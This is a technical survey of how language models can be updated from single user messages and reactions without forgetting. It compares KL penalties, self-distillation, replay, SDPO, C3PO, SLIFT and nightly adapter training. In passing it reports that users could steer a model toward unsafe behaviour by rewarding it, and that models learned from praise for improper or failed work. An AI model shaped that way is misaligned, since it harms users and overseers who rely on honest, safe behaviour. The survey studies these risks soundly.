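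The choice of prompts matters more than the choice of λ. The penalty works against the user's request on a question about tomorrow's weather, where the answer should change, but not on a question about mortgages, where it should stay the same. A single message supplies only prompts of the first kind, so the developer has to add the second. For the Celsius request, these should include near-scope prompts, such as a quotation from an American novel, and unrelated ones in French, arithmetic and code. They don't need reference answers, because the penalty compares the updated model's probabilities with the old model's. But it doesn't directly protect subjects that the prompts leave out.

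### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Nobody can list all of a language model's abilities, so it is impossible to measure how an update changes every one of them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a warning sign of forgetting that needs only prompts from the new task.

They first compared SFT with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Wang, Yang and colleagues used on one math problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The GRPO runs rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the SFT models had forgotten more than the GRPO models. A model that controls a simulated robot arm showed the same pattern.

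To test possible causes, they turned to a small network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the new task, any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different sets of answers were equally good. They trained the network on digits alone, about 500 times per method, and measured what it forgot about clothing. They then checked how much of the variation in forgetting each measure could account for:

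| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting accounted for (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 93% |
| Size of weight changes (best of three measures) | 58% |
| Size of changes in internal representations (best of two) | 55% |

Forgetting plotted against forward KL fell on the same curve for all the methods. R² was lower for the language models, at 71%.

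If staying close to the old model limits forgetting, SFT should do as well as reinforcement learning when its target answers are close enough to the old model's. An experiment tested this on a task where any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit. It drew the SFT labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the old network's. For example, if the old network sees a 4 and gives 30% to the label 4, 10% to 8, 10% to the other even labels combined and 50% to odd ones, the closest correct distribution drops the odd labels and doubles the rest, to 60%, 20% and 20%. SFT on labels drawn this way forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT that labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 was just as correct but forgot more.

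For the Celsius request, the corresponding target is the old model's answers, filtered to those in Celsius. If 20% of its answers already use Celsius, the reverse KL between the filtered and original distributions is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. If only 2% do, it is 3.91. No model that always uses Celsius can be closer to the old one by this measure. Answers from another model would usually be further away, because their wording also differs in ways the user didn't ask for.

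### A weaker link in other experiments

Chen and colleagues confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic puzzles, GRPO raised its accuracy by 60.4 percentage points without lowering its performance on other tasks. SFT on answers from a larger model raised accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4 points.

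But KL divergence predicted forgetting much less well across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, where the correlation was 0.52 (a linear R² of about 27%). The results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the MMLU knowledge test and the puzzles show some of the exceptions. "Loss" is the average fall on other tasks in percentage points.

| Training method | KL, MMLU | Loss, MMLU | KL, puzzles | Loss, puzzles |
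|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original model's correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting on both tasks, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal would predict, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher divergence forgot less. The scale of divergence also differs greatly between tasks. GRPO had a divergence of 34.9 on the puzzles with almost no forgetting, while SFT had a divergence of only 3.0 on MMLU and lost 14 points. Pooling tasks with such different scales can lower the correlation even if KL predicts forgetting well within each task. A developer could reasonably use KL to compare several versions of the same Celsius update, but one cutoff for every update would not work.

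In the first row, training on the original model's correct answers caused severe forgetting, even though the same filtering gave the closest distribution in the digit experiment. A likely reason is that the researchers drew only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice. A model can memorize the wording of a few long answers and end up far from the distribution they came from. This is much less likely with digits, which have only ten possible labels.

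When the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, meaning text the current model has just written, accounted for most of the protection against forgetting. A developer training on the old model's Celsius answers should therefore have the model write new ones between passes.

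### A theory with two kinds of output

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze a model that produces two kinds of output, old and new. Let w be the probability it gives to the old kind. If the two kinds don't overlap and the training data contain only new outputs, the forward KL that SFT minimizes is

log [1 / (1 − w)] + a term that does not depend on w

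The first term is 1.39 when w is 0.75, 0.69 when w is 0.5, and zero when w is zero. Training therefore pushes w to zero, even if the model still represents the old outputs perfectly. By contrast, they measure reverse KL from a target that reserves a share a for old outputs, and in their analysis it is lowest when w equals a.

This comparison changes both the target and the direction of the divergence. By the paper's formulas, forward KL toward the mixed target is also lowest at w = a. Reverse KL toward new outputs alone would be infinite for any w above zero, so minimizing it would also eliminate the old outputs. Much of the protection therefore comes from including the old behavior in the target, as a KL penalty does. The theory explains less well why GRPO forgot so little without a penalty.

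How much a model forgets also depends on its starting distribution. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, moving a model with a single bell curve toward new data caused slightly more forgetting with reverse KL than with forward KL. When the model had separate curves for old and new behavior, reverse KL left the old curve largely intact, but it began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from where the model started.

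### Using the model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a user's message seldom provides. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get on-policy training without one. Their method relies on the fact that a model often behaves correctly when the new information is in its prompt. A copy with the information, the teacher, trains a copy without it, the student:

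1. The student sees only a question. The teacher sees the question and an example of a good response, with an instruction to answer in its own way.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. At every position in that answer, both copies calculate probabilities for the next token.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's.

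Suppose the teacher's prompt contains the Celsius request and the student begins a forecast with "The high will be 64". The teacher would give "18" a higher probability than "64", so training makes "18" more likely. After "64", even the teacher would probably continue with "°F", so most of the useful correction is to the number. On a question about mortgages, the two copies should nearly agree, so training changes little. But if the teacher applies the request where it is irrelevant, as Stephan and colleagues saw models do with instructions in their prompts, the student learns that mistake.

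Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on three tasks. "Old" is the average score on the six benchmarks used in *RL's Razor*.

| Method | Chemistry, new | Chemistry, old | Tool use, new | Tool use, old | Medicine, new | Medicine, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
| SFT | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
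| Self-distillation | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

The model learned more and forgot much less with self-distillation than with SFT. Self-distillation still caused one sizeable loss that doesn't show in the averages. Training on chemistry lowered the model's score on following explicit instructions from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation and to 35.3% with SFT.

The teacher was also closer to the original model than the SFT model was. On tool use, its divergence was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the SFT model, and the teacher solved every example. Training the student on answers the teacher wrote in advance worked less well, so training on the student's own answers was important too.

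The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training. Strict accuracy was 89% with self-distillation and 80% with SFT. On questions that depended on the new facts without mentioning them directly, the scores were 98% and 80%. However, the teacher in these self-distillation runs saw a worked answer as well as the article. When it saw only the article, strict accuracy fell to 75%, below SFT's 80%. A user's message, like the article, usually gives the information without a worked answer.

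The method has other limits:

- **Model size.** A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, because it made poor use of the examples in its prompt. The advantage over SFT was four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion.
- **Cost.** Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.
- **Copied phrases.** The student sometimes began with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.
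- **Large changes of style.** The method struggled to teach a model to write out its reasoning if it did not already do so.

### When self-distillation forgets more

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, a related method whose teacher is given feedback or a correct solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on competition mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the original model. After the last stage, its scores had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and 9.9% on tool use, where the original model scored 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

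A teacher can provably pull the student further from the old model than success requires. Suppose 20% of the old model's answers are correct, split equally between two phrasings. The closest distribution that is always correct gives each phrasing 50%, and its reverse KL from the old model is 1.61. A teacher that always uses the first phrasing is just as correct, but its reverse KL is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. GRPO gives both phrasings the same reward. Self-distillation trains the student to match the teacher on every token, including its habits of format and wording.

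How quickly the teacher changes also matters, and the two studies disagree about the best rate. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got worse results from a frozen teacher, which could not benefit from what the student had learned, but training became unstable when the student served directly as its own teacher. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' sequence, moving the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at each step caused collapse after the third stage.

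Wang, Zhao and colleagues improved their mathematics results by replacing the teacher with a copy of the student every ten steps and freezing it in between. This gave an average accuracy of 72.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 71.9% for a permanently frozen teacher and 65.3% for the one that moved by 5% at each step. An update from one message may last only a few dozen steps, so a frozen teacher has little time to become outdated and is probably the safer choice.

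Averaging the new weights equally with the old ones after training also reduced forgetting. Mathematics training had lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. Averaging brought it back to 62.3% but lost some of the gain in mathematics. A developer can try this without more data.

### Why SFT won in one comparison

O'Neill and colleagues also included distillation in their experiment with twenty invented facts. Only the teacher had the current fact in its prompt. In the off-policy version, the teacher generated one answer to each of the 24 training prompts in advance. In the on-policy versions, the student generated a new answer at every step. After the last update, strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts was as follows.

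| Training method | Earlier facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SFT on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| SFT on varied examples | 46% |

On-policy distillation kept about twice as much as off-policy distillation, which agrees with the other studies. Surprisingly, SFT on varied examples did best, even though it is off-policy.

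One explanation is the quality of the target answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the SFT examples, which stated the fact and its consequences outright. The distillation teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model that was given only the fact. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that self-distillation works poorly in small models and that removing the worked answer lowers performance by 14 points. But a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation, because the original model answered most of the test questions correctly when it had the fact in its prompt.

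The facts also contradicted what the model would have said before training. When asked how to melt Zorvathine, the student is likely to start by suggesting heat. The teacher then gives probabilities for the rest of an answer that started wrong, so the student gets little practice at writing the correct one. With only 24 steps per fact and one answer per step, the student may seldom generate the tokens that would help it learn the fact. SFT trains the model on the correct answer at every step. Chen and colleagues' simulation also suggests that on-policy training loses some of its advantage when the target is far from the model's starting point.

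The studies also measured different things. O'Neill and colleagues measured how many newly taught facts the model could still use, which depends on how well it learned each fact to begin with. The other studies mainly measured abilities the model had before training. SFT on varied examples could teach the facts best and still damage those abilities more, and it did lower the model's score on the general test considerably.

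On-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, suits the Celsius request better than an invented fact, because the model's own answers to the request will include some that the teacher can reinforce. For new facts, the evidence better supports SFT on varied examples.

### Replaying old training data

Replay, or mixing in old training data, restores some of the variety that a single message lacks. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured how much old data a model needs. The team pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then finetuned them on twelve kinds of text, such as emails, scientific papers and computer code, with 0% to 5% web text mixed in. They compared 1,500 runs in total.

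They conclude that 1% is enough to prevent the model from forgetting its pretraining data, with little effect on how well it learns the new text. Their fitted formula gives a more detailed picture:

rise in pretraining loss = A · Dᵇ / [(1 + Bp) · N]ᵃ + E

Here D is the number of unique finetuning tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the share of replayed data. The constants A, B, E, a and b depend on the kind of text. More finetuning data increases forgetting, and a larger model reduces it. For scientific papers, B is 544, so 1% replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times as large. Compared with no replay, 1% replay reduces the first term to about a quarter for scientific papers, about half for Wikipedia and less than 4% for mathematics exercises. Replaying 1% is therefore very effective for so little added data, but it does not prevent forgetting completely.

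It is also more than Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's theory would suggest. In their model, the share of old outputs after SFT exactly equals their share of the training data, so 1% replay would leave w at only 1%. A likely reason is that their model has no prompts. A real language model can use the opening of a passage to distinguish an email from a web page, so rare examples of web pages can maintain its predictions on them without competing against the emails.

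The 1% figure doesn't transfer directly to an update from one message. The smallest finetuning set had 300,000 tokens, while 64 short sentences about Celsius have about 900. One percent of that batch is less than one sentence, which can't represent French, arithmetic and code. Bethune and colleagues also chose the point in each run where the loss on held-out target text was lowest, and a single message provides no such text. A developer would need a much larger share of replay, perhaps most of the batch, but the experiment doesn't show how large.

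Replay is even harder for a deployed assistant, which has usually gone through several kinds of training. After learning from web text, it may have learned to answer questions through SFT, to prefer some answers through DPO, and to solve problems through reinforcement learning. Replaying web text rehearses only the first stage. It doesn't directly preserve the model's tone or refusals, and may pull its style back toward that of ordinary web pages. Replaying the later stages would require the data and loss function from each stage and, for reinforcement learning, the systems that scored the answers. The stored answers also came from earlier versions of the model, so they are no longer on-policy. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan add that replay can be inefficient for large models, and impossible for a developer who has no access to the weights.

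A saved copy of the old model can replace much of this data, because its answers reflect every stage of its training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a repair of this kind after SFT, using the old model as the teacher on general-purpose prompts. After training on tool use, the repair raised the average on old tasks from 56.0% to 63.7%, close to the original 65.5%, and left the new skill almost unchanged. It worked less well after training on chemistry, raising the instruction-following score only from 35.3% to 52.9%, far below the original 74.3%.

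## Learning from how users react, week after week

Users rarely write an ideal answer or grade the one they got, but they often react to it. They ask for a shorter version, repeat a question that the model misread, or say thanks and leave. A deployed system could learn from these reactions without asking anyone for labels, if it can recognize which ones to ignore and turn the rest into training signals.

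### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply SDPO to ordinary conversations. This is the self-distillation method that caused so much forgetting in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' sequence of tasks. Each training item consists of the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). The model calculates the probability of its old answer twice, once from x alone and once with o added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. The score of token yᵢ is the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

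Aᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, and the model doesn't have to write a new one.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Invented probabilities show how the scores work:

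| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Most of the training signal falls on the comma, where the model carried on instead of stopping. By the word "is", the sentence has already broken the instruction, so the user's reply makes no difference to how it continues. A single reward for the whole answer would have penalized "YES" as well. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between a one-bit reward and a full demonstration in how much information it carries.

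If the user changes the subject, the scores should be close to zero. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the second request barely changed the probabilities of the words in the email.

The scores are less informative about what the model should have written. Suppose it forecasts a high of 64 °F and the user replies, "Please give temperatures in Celsius from now on." If the reply lowers the probability of "64" from 0.6 to 0.03, the token's score is −3.0 and training makes the token less likely. The probability it loses goes mostly to tokens that were already likely, so "65" may gain more than "18". Averaged over many sampled answers, the update is the same as moving the model toward all the probabilities it gives when the reply is in its context, and "18" rises as it should. But a single message comes with only one answer, so there is nothing to average. A developer can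 avoid this problem by comparing the full distributions at each position. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the sampled version because it is simpler.

They also prove that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the user's unstated reward. One assumption is that the model treats the reply as evidence about which answer came before it. A model that literally did this would make "YES, water is wet" more likely after the complaint, because that answer provokes the complaint. In practice, the method depends on the model using the message as guidance, which Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest smaller models do less reliably.

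### Personalization with simulated users

To test personalization, Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly text. A judge preferred the updated model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. At 16 interactions per batch, those totals correspond to about 3 and 12 gradient steps. The updated model also matched or beat the original model when the original had the user's preference in its prompt.

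In another run, the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. A third experiment introduced three compatible preferences to Qwen3-8B, one every 500 interactions. The model still followed the earlier ones at the end of the 1,500 interactions.

These runs do not show whether the model lost anything else. Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge for the summaries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played both roles for the three preferences. The judge was instructed to compare style and ignore factual accuracy, so a model that had started making factual mistakes could still have won 95% of the comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no tests of general ability for the personalized models.

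The 50 interactions were also about different texts, which made them much more varied than 64 rewordings of one request. The simulated user wanted the same style every time, so the experiment included no prompts where the preference should not apply.

### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues did test general ability after training on real conversations between people and ChatGPT models. They used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which were selected because the users' replies contain feedback, and an equally large random sample from the larger WildChat logs. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, IFEval checks whether the model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding.

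| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| SDPO, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| SDPO, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| SDPO, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| SFT, selected conversations | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

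SDPO caused no broad loss, although the smaller model got slightly worse at the hard prompts. SFT lowered every score in the table, but it was at a serious disadvantage because it trained the model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Li and colleagues got a worse result when they ran SDPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 real interactions from WildFB, another selection from the same logs, and its scores fell on all four tests. IFEval dropped from 82.6 to 79.8, AlpacaEval from 44.5 to 41.8 and MMLU-Pro from 62.3 to 60.5. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model also declined on every test. SFT did less damage, lowering Qwen3-8B's score by at most 1.2 points on any test, because its target answers were revisions that took the feedback into account.

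Li and colleagues used the original learning rate and number of passes through the data, but trained a LoRA adapter and chose different conversations. They did not test which difference mattered. SDPO was also a baseline for their own method, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully. Still, given both results, a developer can't assume SDPO is safe on real conversations without testing it.

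### Where a preference applies

The user's request for Celsius doesn't specify where it applies, and SDPO scores only the tokens of the forecast that prompted it. The update also affects responses to other prompts, depending on how similar their gradients are to the forecast's, and this need not match the scope the user intended.

A user's reaction may also not show whether the model should change for other users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model classify whether real users' feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It classified only 47.9% of cases that way, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Remembering this preference would be useful for that user, but vegan recipes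 would be a poor default for everyone who asks about pasta.

Stephan and colleagues deal with scope by also training the model on prompts where the feedback does not apply. Their method, C3PO, uses the loss

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near scope)

For in-scope prompts, the preferred answer is the model's revision of its original answer to follow the feedback, and the rejected answer is the original. For the other prompts, the SFT targets are the original model's answers. The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts for each. They scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (ideally 1) and how much its behavior changed elsewhere (ideally 0).

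| Method | Improvement in scope | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, after reasoning about relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| SFT on revised answers and original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

DPO alone changed the model more where the feedback did not apply than where it did. C3PO kept most of the improvement from putting the feedback in the prompt, with less than a third of the side effect. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and a current model would probably be better at recognizing when an instruction in its prompt is relevant.

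Stephan and colleagues also tried replacing SFT on the original answers with a KL penalty that preserved the full token probabilities on those prompts. The model then followed the feedback much less well on prompts where it applied. A strict penalty on poorly chosen prompts can therefore stop the model from learning the request, even when the request applies to none of them.

C3PO starts from a one-sentence instruction, but real replies often mix several points. Li and colleagues first have the model split each message into points and sort them into corrections, refinements and points that give no reliable direction, such as a new request. In the real feedback they used with Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points were corrections, 43% refinements and 38% gave no reliable direction. A stronger model checked a sample of the labels from Qwen3-8B and Ministral and agreed with about 84% of them.

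Their method, SLIFT, then trains two LoRA adapters:

- **The Generalist** learns only from corrections. Its loss is KL(p‖p_hindsight) + 0.5 · KL(p‖p_old), where p_hindsight is the original model's distribution with the corrections in its prompt. The second term is a reverse KL penalty.
- **The Specialist** learns from refinements. It reads a question and the Generalist's answer, then either approves the answer or writes a short instruction for improving it. In the second case, the Generalist revises the answer once.

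Qwen3-8B's IFEval score rose from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7 after the model was trained on the same 15,000 interactions on which SDPO had done badly. Its MMLU-Pro score barely changed, at 62.2. Its average score on MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, rose from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for SDPO.

Some of this gain came from keeping refinements out of the default behavior. When Li and colleagues trained the Generalist on both corrections and refinements and dropped the Specialist, the IFEval score reached only 82.9. The Specialist also needed examples of answers it should leave alone. Without them, the IFEval score fell to 72.2, more than ten points below the original model's. With them, Ministral's Specialist led to changes in 13% of the IFEval answers and none of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro answers.

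SLIFT keeps the Celsius request from affecting other users, but it doesn't carry the preference into later conversations with the user who made it. The request is a refinement, and the Specialist is instructed not to assume a preference that isn't evident in the question or the answer. If the same user opens a new conversation and asks how warm Chicago will be tomorrow, neither the question nor a forecast in Fahrenheit shows the user's preference for Celsius. To apply it, the system has to identify the user.

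### How much a reaction tells the model

User complaints contain information that a model often can't find by rereading its answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers that real users had criticized and asked models to improve them, with or without the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% of cases with the criticism and 26% without it.

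These figures are approximate, because human annotators and the model that judged the fixes agreed only slightly more than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.24). The researchers also tested good answers into which they had inserted known errors. Agreement there was much higher (0.81), and feedback again raised the success rate, from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticized, then trained a model on the rewrites. The stronger model either used the criticism or started again from the question alone. Using the criticism helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

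Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers judged the answers. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's comparison on one dataset, a reward model scored rewrites that used the criticism above fresh answers 48% of the time when it was given the criticism, but only 19% of the time when it was not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real cases where Gemini had fixed the problem only with the help of feedback, and their judge, a stronger Gemini model, chose the fixed answer in 34% of them. A system that uses another model to judge whether an update helped could therefore reject the updates it would learn the most from.

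Praise is less useful than criticism. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that praise was rare, and that users sometimes gave it because the model had complied with an improper request. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could deliberately steer a model toward unsafe behavior by rewarding that behavior over many conversations.

Simulated users make learning from reactions look easier than it is. Li and colleagues counted feedback as fully usable if it concerned the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Of the feedback they examined, 97% of the simulated feedback and 50% of the real feedback met all four criteria.

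### Training every night

Misreading a user's reaction does more harm if the system keeps training on the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this with small Qwen3 models that worked on tasks by day and updated a rank-8 LoRA adapter each night. The study covers 127 runs, called lives, that lasted from 14 days to a year, all with simulated users.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a request, searches for a product and buys it. The model had 0.6 billion parameters and attempted 30 new tasks a day. After each attempt, the user reacted and a judge decided whether the attempt should become a lesson. At night, SFT trained the adapter on the accepted attempts and recent lessons. Kongsilp then tested the model on 50 held-out tasks, scoring each from 0 to 100 by how well the purchase matched the request. Attempts scoring below 50 counted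 as failures.

The first experiment compared ways of choosing the lessons, with a user who reacted plainly to the result:

| Judge | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model, reviewing its own attempt | 27.0 |
| The model, reviewing its attempt and the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then declined. By day 7 they scored 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. Kongsilp ran the version with the user's words five more times, for a year each, and the average score ended at 5. A year-long run that used the true outcome ended at 61. Four adapter designs, including two that froze older adapters, failed to stop the decline over 14 days.

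Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model that was given the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt. It could accept the attempt, reject it or abstain. An early version did reasonably well with the plain user, averaging 39.7 after 14 days.

In the next version, realistic users sometimes gave up politely, and in three of the five runs the judge mistook one to three of these messages for success on the first night. Scores in all three runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. In one case, the model had bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The judge gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence.

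The first night is so risky because the model has few real successes to outweigh the failures that the judge mistakes for success. Before training, the model bought something in only about 19% of its attempts, so about 24 of the first day's 30 attempts would end without a purchase. The simulated user gave up after about half of those, or about 12. On recorded reactions, this judge misread 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, so at a rough estimate it would accept two failures on the first night.

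In Kongsilp's third version, the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and abstained if it was not. This reduced misreadings from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the judge also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome runs. The fifth fell to zero after learning on the first night from a single case where the judge misread a user giving up.

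The four successful runs then declined to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. By then they were no better than runs in which the model judged itself, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two lessons a day, while the true-outcome runs had learned from about 20.

Kongsilp does not establish what caused the fading, but repetition may have contributed. The nightly training data held the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so at two new lessons a day, each would stay in use for about three weeks, compared with about two days in the true-outcome runs. But some runs in the earlier experiments had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for 14 days. Training on the true outcome with only two lessons a day would help identify the cause.

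Kongsilp calls the sudden failures collapse, but the term has a narrower meaning here than in the work on model editing. In WebShop, the model mostly learned to finish a purchase. When trained with true outcomes as the judge, it bought something in 99% of the test tasks by day 14, while the collapsed models did so in 4%. The quality of the purchases hardly changed. The WebShop tests do not show whether the collapsed models could still write ordinary text or answer questions.

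Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped succeeding can only supply failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all the runs started from about the same level. A separate judge read the reactions in 20 runs with realistic or plain users. In seven of these, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs collapsed, compared with none of the other 13.

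The comparison with true outcomes has another weakness. Under every other judge, the model could retry an attempt the judge had rejected, and training then included a DPO term to make a successful retry more likely relative to the failed attempt. The true-outcome runs had no retries and no DPO. Some of the decline under the other judges may therefore have come from DPO, which can make even preferred answers less likely.

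### When the user can't see the result

Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders for a simulated customer. The customer sees the conversation but not the database that shows whether the model did the job. In one run, a customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't finish the task, but the customer thanked it and wrote, "That is all I needed."

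The strict judge interpreted such messages correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%, averaged over three runs.

Training on true outcomes also lowered the success rate, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the training examples came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. Correct examples can still cause forgetting if they cover too few subjects. The size of these changes is uncertain because there were only three runs and no untrained model for comparison.

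Interpreting the customers' reactions more accurately would not solve the problem in the customer-service test, because the customers did not know that the model had failed. Kongsilp suggests also learning from what users do later, such as returning an item or canceling a booking, but has not tested this. In the Celsius case, the user can see immediately whether a forecast uses the right unit, so a clear "perfect, that's what I wanted" is good evidence that it does. The same message is almost no evidence that 18 °C is an accurate forecast, because the user can't check that until tomorrow.

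## Storing a preference as text, in a personal adapter or in shared weights

A system can learn from a user's message by writing a text note, training an adapter that is loaded only in that user's conversations, or training the weights that all users share. This choice determines which users are affected if the system misinterprets the message.

| | Text note | Personal adapter | Shared weights |
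|---|---|---|---|
| Who a bad update harms | One user, in answers that use the note | One user, possibly in every answer | Potentially every user |
| How to undo it | Edit or delete the note | Load an earlier adapter, or retrain without the message | Restore the earlier model, losing what it learned from other users too |
| Main cost | Reading the note again and again | Training, testing and storing an adapter for each user | Collecting and filtering feedback, then testing a large release |

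### How assistants keep notes

ChatGPT and Claude both personalize their answers with stored text. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, custom instructions that the user writes, and saved memories, which are details that the user asked it to keep or that it selected as useful. Depending on the plan, it can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches these sources only when that is likely to improve a response. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate memories, while the current one continually rewrites a broader summary.

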